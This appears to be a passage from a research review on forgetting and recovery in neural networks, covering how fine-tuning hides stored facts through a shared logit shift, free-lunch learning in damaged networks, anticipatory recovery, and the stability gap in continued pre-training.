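Erosion has a different cause. Besides the common shift, each old hidden state moves slightly on its own, because its key overlaps a little more with some new keys than with others. These movements accumulate for as long as the new facts produce errors, and the equations contain no term that would undo them. Their direction is related to how similar the keys are. When the network got a fact in A wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer of a randomly chosen new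 fact. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) also models factual recall as an associative memory. In its account, the overlap between new and stored keys determines which old facts the training disturbs, and researchers could measure this overlap before training starts.

To see how much of the remaining loss was erosion, Palit and colleagues removed the part of the change in W₁ that acts on the shared vector μ. This raised recall of A from 17% to 100% at the lowest point, and from 55% to 91% after about 1,000 steps. Most of the knowledge that seemed lost at the later stage (36 of 45 percentage points) was therefore still present but hidden, though the eroded share had grown.

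Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent the erosion. When the researchers removed the shared part of every update during training, recall of A never collapsed and the network still learned the new facts, but after 5,000 steps it recalled 45% of A, compared with 51% after ordinary training. Replay also reduced the collapse more than the erosion. Mixing 16 of the 128 old facts into the training raised the lowest recall of the other old facts from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

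### Subtracting the shift in the Transformer

The small network was built to show the effect, so it matters more whether the same thing happens in a Transformer. To test this, Palit and colleagues recorded how the logits of every fact in A had changed since the start of fine-tuning, averaged these changes over all facts about the same attribute, and subtracted the average from each fact's logits. Recall then no longer collapsed and stayed almost perfect, apart from a slow decline. In the version with MLP blocks, the subtraction raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%.

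This is strong evidence that the model still held the facts. The subtracted vector is the same for all 2,000 people in A, so it can't contain any information about who was born where. However, the method is practical only for diagnosis, because repairing the model this way requires the old facts and the original model's logits for them.

The researchers also did the reverse and kept only the average change. This also produced a collapse and a recovery, but the collapse was shallower than in the real model. The common shift seems to bring the old facts close to being lost, and the small movements specific to each fact then cause the model to lose many of them. Those small movements alone did not cause a collapse in either version of the Transformer.

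To find where the shift was stored, the researchers took the model at its lowest point and restored one group of weights at a time to its original values. In the Transformer without MLP blocks, restoring the attention weights that determine what information the model passes on removed 84% of the shift, while restoring those that determine which tokens it attends to removed 11%. In the Transformer with MLP blocks, the MLP weights and the attention weights that determine what information the model passes on each accounted for a little under half of the shift.

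### Learning rate, batch size and number of new facts

If the shift reverses when the model has learned enough about the new facts, the timing of the recovery should depend on that learning, not on the number of training steps. Palit and colleagues tested this by halving and doubling the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per step). The lowest point ranged from step 34 to step 100 across these settings, but the model always recalled between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that point. With MLP blocks, the range was 23% to 33%.

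The accuracy on new facts at which recovery begins varies, though. When the researchers fine-tuned the Transformer on 125 new people instead of 500, it recalled 89% of the new facts when recall of the old ones was lowest, compared with 38% for the full set. The collapse was also shallower, and in the version with MLP blocks, recall of the old facts never fell below 90%. In the small network, where they could track the individual margin directly, the shift peaked when that margin turned positive, whatever the learning rate, batch size or number of facts. Accuracy on the new facts only roughly tracks the margin, so someone watching a training run couldn't use it to predict when old abilities will start to return.

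A higher learning rate also made the collapse deeper, and with MLP blocks, halving the rate left only a shallow collapse. The equations don't explain this because they treat training as a continuous process in which the learning rate changes only its speed. Findings such as those of Marek and colleagues show that lower learning rates reduce forgetting, but this result suggests that some of the forgetting they prevent may be the kind that would have reversed as training continued.

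### OLMo 2 1B

In the Transformer experiments, the researchers arranged the data so that the old and new answers did not mix. Ordinary pre-training text isn't arranged this way, so Palit and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They tracked 422 facts the model had already learned, taken from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. They fine-tuned the model on new facts whose answers began with different tokens from the old answers.

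One set of new facts randomly assigned real employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages to invented people. The other was about real products whose manufacturers the model didn't know. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, but the type of product often helps identify its maker. If a product's name suggests a car, for example, the maker is probably a car company.

Recall of the old facts rose at first, from 87% to about 93% within 30 steps, even though none of them appeared in the training data. The model initially got 54 facts wrong. For 47 of these, it already ranked the correct answer above all other possible answers, but ranked some continuation that wasn't an answer even higher. Fine-tuning on plain statements of fact made answers in general more likely. All the early gains came from those 47 facts, so the gains reflect a change of format rather than new knowledge.

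With 250 invented people, recall of the old facts fell to 28% at step 80, when the model knew almost none of the new ones. Recall recovered as the model learned the new facts, then gradually declined. At step 400 it was 38%, a recovery fraction of 0.17 measured from the original 87%. The best recovery may have been higher, since this is a single checkpoint. With 1,000 people, recall fell further and stayed low for longer. The theory predicts this because each new fact then has less weight in the training and takes longer to learn.

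With real products, recall of the old facts never recovered. It fell to 73% at step 80 and 55% at step 400, by which time the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute this to clues in the product names. A direction that all products share can help the model choose among manufacturers, so the shared margin stays positive and training does not undo the shift. In the equation, if both margins are +1 and σ is 1, the shift settles at s = 1 instead of near zero.

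### Removing one direction from each weight update

If the old facts were still there after fine-tuning on products, some other method should bring them back. The researchers took the difference between each fine-tuned weight matrix and its original. This difference is a sum of matrices that each act along a single direction, and the largest of them is called the top singular component. Early in fine-tuning, the change that all the new facts have in common should make up most of this component. The researchers subtracted the component from its weight matrix, for all 112 weight matrices in OLMo's Transformer layers, and tested the edited model. Training continued from the unedited weights.

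| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, edited | New facts, as trained | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

The removed component held only about 15% of the squared size of a typical update, but for products at step 400, removing it restored 24 of the 32 points that the old facts had lost. Most of the steady decline therefore came from knowledge that was hidden but still in the model.

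The edit also removed about a third of the new product facts at step 400 and more than half of those about invented people, so it might simply be returning the model to an earlier stage of training. The researchers checked this for products by comparing the edited model with the ordinary one when both knew the same share of the new facts. When that share was 34%, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the ordinary one 73%. When it was 66%, the figures were 79% and 72%. The edit is therefore better than returning to an earlier stage of training, but only slightly better at the later of these two points.

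As a control, the researchers subtracted a random matrix of the same size and found no effect on the old facts. This rules out the idea that any disturbance of that size would help. The control is still fairly easy to beat, because a random matrix doesn't move the weights back towards their original values, whereas the edit does. A harder control would shrink the whole update until it had lost the same 15%.

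In the Transformers trained on biographies, the edit did not perfectly match the common shift. With MLP blocks, the edit raised recall from 54% to 100% when recall was lowest, and its effect on the old hidden states pointed almost exactly along the shift. Without MLP blocks, the edit removed only about a quarter of the shift, and recall rose from 12% to 57%. In both versions, the match worsened later in training, as the movements specific to each fact grew.

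### How far the explanation reaches

Palit and colleagues describe their small network as deliberately extreme. They expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker on real data, although the collapse itself may be more general. They studied one pre-trained model and tested only its recall of facts, so the results don't show that a lost reasoning skill would behave the same way.

The weakest part of the argument is the explanation for why recovery depends on the kind of new fact. The authors acknowledge that the two kinds differ in other ways, and the differences are considerable. The invented people have four attributes, with answers drawn from 66 names. The product facts all concern one relation, with 407 possible manufacturers, and some of the old facts are about manufacturers too. Any of these differences could affect how much the model's recall of the old facts declines. A cleaner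 test would use invented people throughout and give half of them names that hint at their employers.

Other studies support the idea that fine-tuning often hides old answers by making the model favour different ones. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, trained three small language models to judge the sentiment of a text and then to name the topic of a news story. They split the probability of a correct old answer y to a question x into two factors:

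p(y | x) = p(y | x, the answer is one of the old answers) × p(the answer is one of the old answers | x)

The second factor fell in all 18 runs, while the first usually improved. Three runs with Pythia, one of the models, ended with 0% accuracy on the sentiment task. When only the two sentiment labels counted, their accuracy was 63%, 78% and 81%. Guessing would give 50%, so 63% is weak evidence of retained knowledge, but 78% and 81% are fairly convincing. The new training lasted only 128 steps, which is too short to tell whether the old answers would have come back.

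Ruscio and colleagues also point to momentum as a cause, which the theory of the common shift leaves out. Most language-model training uses an optimiser with momentum, which moves the weights along a running average of past gradients (the directions that would reduce the loss) as well as the current one. In all 13 runs that they replayed step by step, the stored gradients pushed probability away from the old answers over the course of training, and the current gradient pushed it back towards them. Momentum isn't necessary for a collapse, since the small network of Palit and colleagues collapsed under ordinary gradient descent, but it may make collapses deeper in the larger models, which were trained with it.

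Bigger models that handle images provide similar evidence. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned such a model to count objects. The more likely it became to use number words when captioning unrelated pictures, the more its scores on other tasks had dropped (rank correlation 0.84). The model later recovered part of the loss, but after training on a different skill rather than on more counting.

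*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes two kinds of forgetting, but it uses "erosion" differently, to mean many weak conflicts that add up in a consistent direction and push the model towards other responses. That description fits the common shift at least as well as it fits the slow loss of individual facts, so the two papers' claims about erosion are not interchangeable.

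The evidence is less favourable for forgetting in general text. If fine-tuning moved all final hidden states by the same vector, it would add the same bias to the logits in every context, and a fixed correction for each token could remove it. When Yang applied such a correction without rescaling the logits, the best of the 14 models recovered 9.8% of its lost ability to predict web text. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B recovered 6%. These figures aren't upper limits, because the corrections covered only the 4,096 most frequent tokens and some might have improved with longer fitting.

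Yang's result is evidence against a single bias that affects all text equally, but the common shift could vary across text. Palit and colleagues calculated the shift separately for each attribute, among questions with similar wording. A change along one direction in the weights can affect different contexts by different amounts. In Palit and colleagues' OLMo runs, fine-tuning raised the loss on a small sample of ordinary text, and removing the top component of each update kept that loss close to its original value.

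## Recovery of items that are not being retrained

In the relearning test of Zheng and colleagues, retraining a model on some facts also restored others, and it isn't obvious why. Researchers had seen the same effect in much smaller networks in the 1980s, and some of them later worked out mathematically when to expect it. Their results suggest that a large recovery from a few examples needs a more specific cause than the network storing everything in the same weights.

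### Damaged networks in the 1980s and 1990s

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described the effect in 1986. They trained a small network on 20 word associations, damaged it, and retrained it on 18 of them. Performance on the other two also partly recovered.

*Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (Hinton and Plaut, 1987) tested this with more items. A network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs learned 100 pairs of random patterns of zeros and ones. Training on five new pairs then damaged its performance on the old ones. When the network was retrained on 50 of the old pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as much. This was true even when it was retrained on only 10 pairs and tested on the other 90.

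Their explanation is that each pair depends on many weights, each of which also affects many other pairs. Learning the new pairs moves the weights away from values that suited all the old pairs, and retraining on some of the old pairs moves the weights back toward those values.

In this experiment, each connection in the network had two weights, a slow one for lasting knowledge and a fast one that decayed towards zero. During retraining, the fast weights cancelled the changes that the new pairs had made, so the recovery was meant to wear off as these weights decayed, and the new knowledge would then return. Hinton and Plaut note that their analysis also applies to a network with ordinary weights.

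That analysis covers a simpler network with no hidden units, after random noise has disturbed its weights. Let c be the expected improvement in one item from slightly retraining another, as a share of the improvement from retraining the item itself. If m items are retrained together, an item left out gains c from each of them, while a retrained item gains 1 from its own retraining and c from each of the others. The ratio of the two gains is

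m · c / (1 + (m − 1) · c)

When each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, c is 0.25. Retraining 50 items then gives a ratio of 0.94, and by the same formula retraining 10 gives 0.77. But if each input is −1 or 1 with equal probability, c is only 1/n, where n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 10 retrained items, the ratio is about 0.01. This is because two random patterns of zeros and ones share many ones, whereas long random patterns of +1 and −1 are almost at right angles, so correcting the output for one barely affects the other.

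These ratios hold only at the very start of retraining. As retraining continues, it helps the other items less, because it has already corrected most of the damage that affects the retrained items.

Plaut (1992) found in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* that the location of the damage also affects recovery. His network converted the spellings of 40 short words into features of their meanings. Some connections near the input carried the spelling to an intermediate layer, while others near the output refined a rough meaning into the exact one. Plaut deleted enough connections in one place or the other to lower accuracy from 100% to about 20%, then retrained the network on half the words for 50 passes.

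After damage to the connections that refine meaning, accuracy on the words left out of retraining rose from 20% to 68%, a recovery fraction of 0.6. After damage near the input, the retrained words recovered more slowly and the others didn't improve. Plaut attributes the difference to the connections' roles. Words with similar meanings need similar refinement, so a correction for one also helps others. Near the input, a correction for one word doesn't help the others because spelling is unrelated to meaning.

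In a second simulation, with 100 artificial words, retraining on words whose meanings were unusual for their category helped the remaining words more than retraining on typical ones. Retraining on typical words lowered accuracy on the unusual words left out. A poor result in a relearning test could therefore reflect an unlucky choice of retraining examples rather than lost knowledge.

Plaut was trying to explain why some patients with brain injuries improve on words they have not practised in treatment, while others do not. Max Coltheart and Sally Byng had retrained a patient with a reading impairment on 12 of 24 words containing the letters "-ough". He went from 4 to 12 correct on those words, and from 1 to 7 on the 12 he had not practised. Other patients improved only on the words they practised, possibly because their brains were damaged in different places.

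Another possible explanation for the meaning-refinement result is that the retrained words taught the network something that also applied to the other words. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, criticise earlier accounts for not separating these possibilities. They use "recovery" only for improvement that depends on the original learning, and call improvement that would happen without it "generalization". Separating the two in Plaut's network would take a control like the one Jain and colleagues used for lost skills.

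Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, report that training a network on new, unrelated associations usually improves its imperfect recall of old ones. They attribute this to the very large number of directions in which a network's weights can move, so they expect the effect in many kinds of network.

*Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) describes the recoveries found by Hinton and Plaut and by Atkins and Murre as usually small and limited to the first phase of relearning. It says the same of the recovery that Harvey and Stone found during new learning. Plaut's gain of 48 percentage points, measured over 50 passes of retraining, doesn't fit this description.

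### The geometry of free-lunch learning

Stone and Jupp wanted to prove that relearning some items can lead to lasting recovery of others. In their model, a network learns two sets of associations, A1 and A2, perfectly. Random noise then disturbs its weights, and the network relearns only A2. Free-lunch learning has occurred if the error on A1 is lower after relearning A2 than before.

The simplest case is a network with two weights, one association in each set, and an output that is a weighted sum of the two inputs. The weight settings that give the right answer for one association form a straight line, because a change in one weight can compensate for a change in the other. The two lines cross at a single point, where both answers are right. The noise moves the weights to a random point on a circle around that crossing, and relearning A2 then moves them to the nearest point on A2's line.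 If the inputs have length 1, the error on A1 is the squared distance from A1's line.

For example, let the inputs be (0.6, 0.8) for A1 and (1, 0) for A2. A2 depends only on the first weight, so relearning A2 corrects that weight and leaves the second unchanged.

| Noise in the two weights | Error on A1 before relearning A2 | Error on A1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0.23 |
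| Average over all directions of the same length | 0.50 | 0.32 |

In the top row, the errors in the two weights add up, so correcting one of them helps. In the middle row, the errors cancel, so correcting only one makes the result worse. Relearning can therefore harm an item that is not being retrained, but on average it helps. Stone and Jupp put the chance of an improvement at 0.68 over all possible pairs of associations in a two-weight network.

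For larger networks, let n be the number of weights, n1 and n2 the numbers of associations in A1 and A2, x an input vector and v the noise added to the weights. The inputs and the noise point in random directions, and there are at least as many weights as associations. Stone and Jupp prove four theorems:

1. Relearning A2 improves performance on A1 with a probability above 0.5.
2. The expected gain per association in A1 is (n2/n²) · E[‖x‖²] · E[‖v‖²], where E means the average and ‖x‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the vectors.
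3. If the network grows while n1 and n2 remain fixed fractions of n, the probability of an improvement approaches 1.
4. Learning a new set of the same size instead of relearning A2 produces a smaller expected gain on A1.

The researchers set the average squared length of the inputs to n and that of the noise to 1. The expected error on each untrained association is then 1 before relearning, and the expected gain is n2/n.

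| Weights (n) | Associations relearned (n2) | Expected gain per untrained association | Expected error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 90 | 0.00009 | 0.99991 |

Each relearned association corrects the weights only along the direction of its own input. Relearning 90 associations can correct 90 directions, which repairs most of the damage in a network with 100 weights but little of it in a network with 1,000. Stone and Jupp conclude that removing unused weights should strengthen the effect, and suggest that the brain might prune connections for this purpose.

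The theorem about large networks gives a lower bound on the probability of an improvement, not on its size. With 100 weights and 50 associations in each set, the bound is above 90%. With 1,000 weights, 90 relearned associations and 10 untrained ones, the bound is negative, so only the general guarantee of a probability above 50% remains.

The last theorem supplies a control, which is to train the network on new associations instead of old ones. This also corrects the damage in the directions of their inputs, but it pushes the weights towards new answers, which offsets some of the benefit. If relearning old items helps more than learning new ones, the difference depends on what the network had originally learned. Stone and two colleagues used a similar control with people in an experiment published in 2001. The participants learned the positions of letters on an unfamiliar keyboard, forgot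 some, and relearned a portion. This also improved their memory for the others, although Stone and Jupp note that not every study of people has found such an effect.

### Why a few examples can restore so much in a language model

Most of these assumptions do not hold for language models. The models are nonlinear, and the new data determine the directions in which fine-tuning moves their weights. Stone and Jupp say that their results may have limited applicability to some nonlinear networks. The formula still gives a rough estimate of how much recovery to expect from shared weights alone.

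If a model with a billion weights is retrained on 10,000 old examples, and each example counts as one association, the expected gain, n2/n, is only 0.001%. Each example contains many tokens and so constrains the weights in more than one way, but even 1,000 constraints per example would raise the expected gain only to 1%. In the relearning test of Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy rose from 11% to 96%.

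Even if fine-tuning damages a model along only a few directions, leaving less to correct, that isn't enough by itself to explain why items that are not being retrained recover. In a linear network with 1,000 weights, relearning 10 associations whose inputs point in random directions removes about 1% of the expected error, whether the damage is spread over all directions or lies along just one. Concentrating the damage doesn't help because a small random sample of inputs is unlikely to point along the damaged direction.

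The old examples must also have something in common for retraining some of them to restore the others. When the damage is random, relearning removes a share of an untrained item's error equal to the share of its input (by squared length) that combinations of the retrained inputs can reproduce. If every input has a large component along the same direction, even a few retrained items cover that direction well. The table applies the linear model to a network with 1,000 weights that relearns 10 associations.

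| Inputs | Damage | Error removed from untrained items |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 1% |
| Half of each input's squared length along one shared direction | Random, in all directions | About 46% |
| Half of each input's squared length along one shared direction | Only along the shared direction | About 99% |

These figures are inferred from the linear model and do not appear in Stone and Jupp's paper. They agree with Hinton and Plaut's finding that when the inputs are zeros and ones, transfer between two items doesn't shrink as the network gets larger, because such inputs share a direction. The bottom row also resembles the common shift that Palit and colleagues found.

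If this explanation is right, recovery should rise steeply with the first few retraining examples and then level off, because so few examples can repair only the shared part of the damage. If shared weights were the only cause, recovery would grow in proportion to the number of examples. Researchers could help distinguish the two explanations by retraining copies of the same damaged checkpoint on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 old examples, then testing each copy on the same set of old examples left out of the retraining. The question also matters for unlearning, where a developer needs to know whether retraining on a few removed facts is enough to bring back the rest.

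Researchers would still need to check what the shared direction represents. It might represent the format of the questions, in which case training on new facts in that format could also restore the old answers.

Hinton and Plaut point out that, with enough training, networks tend to use different units for unrelated items, so correcting one item would do less for another. They also warn that retraining may strengthen the retrained answers so much that they compete with the other answers, which would hide a real improvement in them. A relearning test should therefore record both whether the right answer comes first and how the model ranks the old answers, as Palit and colleagues did.

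### Anticipatory recovery

A model can also begin to recover one document while it trains on others, if the documents always come in the same order. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on 100 news articles. They trained it for ten steps on the opening of each article in turn, and went through the list five times in the same order. After each article, they measured the model's loss on all 100.

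On the second pass, the loss on the first article fell while the model trained on it, then rose as the model moved on to others. It peaked around the 60th article and began to fall again. By the time the model returned to the first article, it had undone more than half of the forgetting from that pass. The same happened with the other articles. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery.

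No input contained more than one article, so the model couldn't directly learn that one followed another. Recovery still depended on the order of training. When the researchers kept the first article in place but reshuffled the other 99 on every pass, the loss on the first article kept rising until the model trained on it again.

They measure the effect with a recovery score:

recovery score = (L_max − L_before) / (L_max − L_after)

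L_after is the loss just after the model trains on a document, L_max is the highest loss before the model trains on that document again, and L_before is the loss just before it does. Each is an average over all the documents. If the three values were 1.0, 2.0 and 1.4, the score would be 0.6. The score is the recovery fraction calculated with loss instead of accuracy.

The score measures memory for particular texts, since the researchers trained and tested the model on the same passages. They did not measure whether it regained any skill on a benchmark. In this set-up, a checkpoint saved after the 60th article would show much more forgetting of the first article than one saved after the 100th, even though the model had not trained on the first article in between.

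Among Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, larger models recovered more, and the recovery score rose most sharply between 160 million and 410 million. In versions of Pythia-1B trained from random weights, recovery was noticeable only with at least eight layers and internal vectors of at least 512 numbers. Models trained from random weights recovered less than pre-trained ones, and longer pre-training increased recovery.

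Many of the conditions that helped the model fit each article also increased recovery, including more training steps per article, shorter passages, and the Adam optimiser in place of plain gradient descent. Freezing some layers reduced recovery. With a single step per article, the effect disappeared at the usual learning rate, and a rate ten times higher restored only a little of it. Ordinary pre-training usually uses documents in random order, and often only once each, so it is unlikely to produce a strong version of this effect.

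A fixed order also improved the model's performance on whichever article came next. With 100 articles, Pythia-1B had an average loss of 1.03 on the upcoming article in passes two to five, compared with 1.51 when the order changed on every pass. All four model sizes in this comparison did better with the fixed order.

Free-lunch learning doesn't explain these results. If retraining on any previously learned articles were enough to restore the first, shuffling the same articles should have restored it too. The effect seems to come mainly from the articles just before the one that recovers. When the researchers used 25 articles and reshuffled all but the first and last, the first still showed some recovery. They also repeated 20 articles in a fixed order but inserted 20 to 100 one-off articles after each round, and articles 2 to 20 still recovered before the model was retrained on them.

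Yang and colleagues' evidence favours the explanation that the model comes to represent neighbouring articles in similar ways, so that training on either helps the other. The alternative they considered was that training on one article causes the model to prepare for the next. When they reversed part of the sequence, training on an article helped the one before it almost as much as the one after it. When they plotted the last layer's weights during training, the path formed a spiral that made one turn per pass, so the weights came back near their earlier position shortly before each article returned.

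To show how neighbours could become similar, the researchers built a model simple enough to follow by hand. Each document i is a vector x_i, a slowly changing matrix P turns it into a representation P·x_i, and a fast-changing vector w has to match that representation. In the simplest version, the loss is

loss_i = ½ · ‖P·x_i − w‖²

When training reaches document i, w still matches the representation of document i − 1. The update to P therefore pulls the representation of document i towards that of document i − 1, and w then moves to match document i. Over repeated passes, each representation moves closer to its neighbours', until the representations form a ring. When w matches the last document, it is also close to the first, so the loss on the first document falls before training returns to it.

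This model produces loss curves very like those of the language models, but its anticipatory recovery keeps growing over many passes, whereas in language models the effect reaches full strength within two or three. It also can't explain why the effect is stronger in language models than in the image models the researchers tested. They tested individual training conditions in only one setting, and say that the mathematical basis of the effect needs more work.

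Later work gives some indirect support to the idea that training order shapes a model's representations. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned language models on six datasets, one after another, then trained probes to tell from the activations which dataset an item came from. With Llama-3.1-8B and a method that trains only a small set of added weights, the probes distinguished the first dataset from the last with about 85% accuracy. Mixing the six datasets from the start reduced accuracy to chance (50%). The probes worked equally well when the model saw each training example only once, so this trace of training order doesn't depend on repetition. Anticipatory recovery does depend on repetition, and it also requires neighbouring documents to help each other, which the probes did not test.

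## Drops and rebounds in continued pre-training and task sequences

A model's scores on what it learned earlier can fall and return when developers continue pre-training it on a large new body of text or fine-tune it on a series of different tasks. Developers train models in these ways more often than in a fixed loop over the same documents, which is rare outside experiments like those on anticipatory recovery. In continued pre-training, the scores may return while the model is still training on the new text, but in a series of tasks they may return only when training moves on to the next task.

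### The stability gap in image classifiers

Researchers first described this kind of drop and rebound in networks that classify images. Matthias De Lange and colleagues studied networks that learned several tasks in turn, with replay and other standard protections against forgetting. Early in each new task, the networks lost much of their ability on the old ones, but by the end they did well on them again. De Lange and colleagues called this the stability gap. Earlier studies had mostly missed it because they tested networks only at the end of each task.

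Replay normally uses a small sample of the old data, which might have been too small to prevent a drop. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, tested this by training a network on five image tasks in sequence, each time using all the data from the current task and every earlier one. Accuracy on the first task still dropped severely whenever a new task began.

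A made-up example with two weights, x and y, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at zero. The network does the old task perfectly whenever x + y = 0, and the new task perfectly when x = 1:

old loss = ½ · (x + y)²

new loss = 5 · (x − 1)²

With full replay, training reduces the sum of the two losses. The old loss starts at its minimum, where its gradient is zero, so at first only the new loss moves the weights, pushing x towards 1 and damaging the old task. The old loss then has a nonzero gradient, which lowers y until x + y is back to zero. Without replay, nothing changes y, so the damage is permanent.

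| Training time (learning rate × steps) | Old loss with full replay | Old loss without replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.50 |

The drop is avoidable in this example, because raising x and lowering y by equal amounts would keep the old loss at zero throughout. Hess and colleagues think it is probably avoidable in real networks too. They cite earlier work that found a straight path between a network's old weights and the weights it reached by training on old and new data together, with low old-task loss all along the path.

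To keep training closer to such a path, they used a method called gradient projection. If the training gradient g points more than 90° away from the gradient g_old of the old tasks, the method removes the conflicting part:

g_new = g − [(g · g_old) / (g_old · g_old)] · g_old

Preregistered experiments showed no clear and consistent benefit from this method. A better path may well exist, but the method did not reliably find it.

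In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of the network that causes the drop. An image classifier has a backbone, which turns an image into an internal representation, and a final layer, which turns the representation into a score for each class. The researchers trained networks with a replay memory of 2,000 old images. They then classified test images in two ways: with the final layer, and by finding the class whose average representation was closest to the image's own.

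The gap here is the largest fall in accuracy on an old task, as a share of its accuracy before the new task. With 100 classes of images split into five tasks, the gap was 54% with the final layer and 14% with the class averages. The backbone had therefore kept most of the information needed to recognise the old classes. The 14% figure relies on averages computed from all the old training data, which is not normally available. With averages computed from only the stored images, the gap was 24%.

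As in the common shift that Palit and colleagues found, old information survived while the outputs favoured newer answers. But in these experiments, each task added new classes to the final layer. A language model usually keeps the same vocabulary, so its final layer may account for less of the drop.

A stability gap can also appear when the new data are of the same kind as the old. *Chunking* (Lee and Storkey, 2023) split image collections into chunks with the same mix of classes and trained networks on one chunk at a time. The networks learned each chunk perfectly, but their accuracy on it soon fell to about the level for unseen images.

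One method reached 73.7% accuracy when it trained on all the data together, 63.4% when the data were split into ten similar chunks, and 53.0% when each chunk contained different classes. Splitting the data thus accounted for about half of the total drop in accuracy. Lee and Storkey also report a stability gap with similar chunks, so a drop at the start of new training is not enough to show that the new data conflict with the old.

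### Continued pre-training on medical text

In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024), Guo, Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with about three billion weights, on 50 billion tokens of medical text in a single pass. To collect this text, they trained a simple language model on medical writing and kept the web pages it predicted best.

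They tested OpenLLaMA on four sets of medical questions after every 5 billion tokens. The average score fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then gradually rose above its original level. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, showed the same pattern. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) fell steadily on Wikipedia text about medical terms, which means the models were getting better at predicting medical text even while their scores on medical questions were falling.

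Guo and colleagues also saw a drop and rebound when the new text was general rather than specialised. They trained Pythia-410M, a smaller open model, on 100 billion tokens of web text from 2021 and 2022, newer than its original training data. Its average score on ten common-sense tests dropped markedly, then gradually rose.

The fall in medical scores is weak evidence that OpenLLaMA lost medical knowledge, because the model had shown very little to begin with. In the researchers' final comparison of methods, the original model scored between 25.4% and 25.6% on three of the four tests, which have four options per question. Corrected for guessing, these scores mean it could answer fewer than 1% of the questions.

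The exception was its score of 68.4% on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. If the other scores stayed near chance, a one-point fall in the average would require a four-point fall on PubMedQA, or 20 of its 500 questions. The stronger evidence is that OpenLLaMA's average on the ten common-sense tests also fell and recovered during the medical training.

### The explanation by competing gradients

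Guo and colleagues adapt an explanation that De Lange and colleagues gave for image classifiers. It splits the training gradient into two parts:

gradient = α · plasticity gradient + (1 − α) · stability gradient

The plasticity gradient improves performance on the new task, the stability gradient protects performance on the old ones, and α sets their relative weight. At the start of new training, the plasticity gradient is much larger, so scores on the old tasks fall. As they fall, the stability gradient grows, while the plasticity gradient shrinks because the model is learning the new task. Eventually the two gradients balance, and the old scores recover.

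With replay, the stability gradient comes from the loss on the old data, as in the two-weight example. The objective in plain continued pre-training doesn't include that loss. Guo and colleagues assume that medical scores depend partly on a general ability to follow instructions, which the training first damages and then restores. OpenLLaMA had no instruction training, so this ability can only mean something like answering questions in the format of the tests.

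The new text could help to restore this ability, since medical writing also uses ordinary grammar and general knowledge. OpenLLaMA had probably also seen some of the medical text before, because Guo and colleagues took it from RefinedWeb, a large collection of web pages that they describe as the model's pre-training data. The run may therefore have included a good deal of accidental replay. The Pythia run is a better test of recovery on new text, although its old and new data still had much in common.

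The researchers' direct evidence is that, early in training, the relative change in the weights of the five layers nearest the input was more than 1.35 times that in the five layers nearest the output. They take the layers near the output to contain the skills needed for particular tasks, and conclude that the stability gradient there was too small. But a small change could equally mean that the training had left those skills mostly intact.

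Freezing the top five layers kept them from changing, but raised the final medical average only from 37.4% to 37.6%. If changes in those layers had caused the drop, we might expect freezing them to have helped more. This doesn't settle the question, though, because a final score could miss a benefit early in training.

A direct test would measure the gradient on a sample of the original pre-training text throughout the run. If the explanation is right, this gradient should start small, grow as the old scores fall, and point against the gradient from the new text. The recovery could also come from the common shift shrinking. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, recall recovered as that shift shrank, even though the training data contained no old facts.

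### Three remedies and their results

Guo and colleagues suggest shortening the drop by training several times on a smaller set of text, which exposes the model to less new material. They also suggest choosing the text most like good medical writing and mixing in other text in the proportions used for pre-training. For OpenLLaMA, they followed the published mix for the original Llama model but replaced its web text, 82% of the total, with medical text.

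Four passes through 5 billion tokens is 20 billion training tokens, or 40% of the original budget. The table gives the average medical test score at the end of each run.

| Training | Tokens | Medical average |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 36.2% |
| All the medical text, one pass | 50 billion | 37.4% |
| Same, bottom five layers frozen | 50 billion | 36.5% |
| Same, 10% random replay | 50 billion | 37.5% |
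| Same, learning rate raised and lowered again | 50 billion | 37.7% |
| Best medical text repeated, 10% random replay | 20 billion | 38.5% |
| All three remedies | 20 billion | 40.7% |

The 38.5% looks like an error, because the four scores it averages have a mean of 39.6%. If those scores are right, using the pre-training mix instead of random replay added about 1.2 points, not 2.2. Nearly half of the improvement from 36.2% to 40.7% came from one test, MedMCQA, where the score rose from 25.4% to 34.0%.

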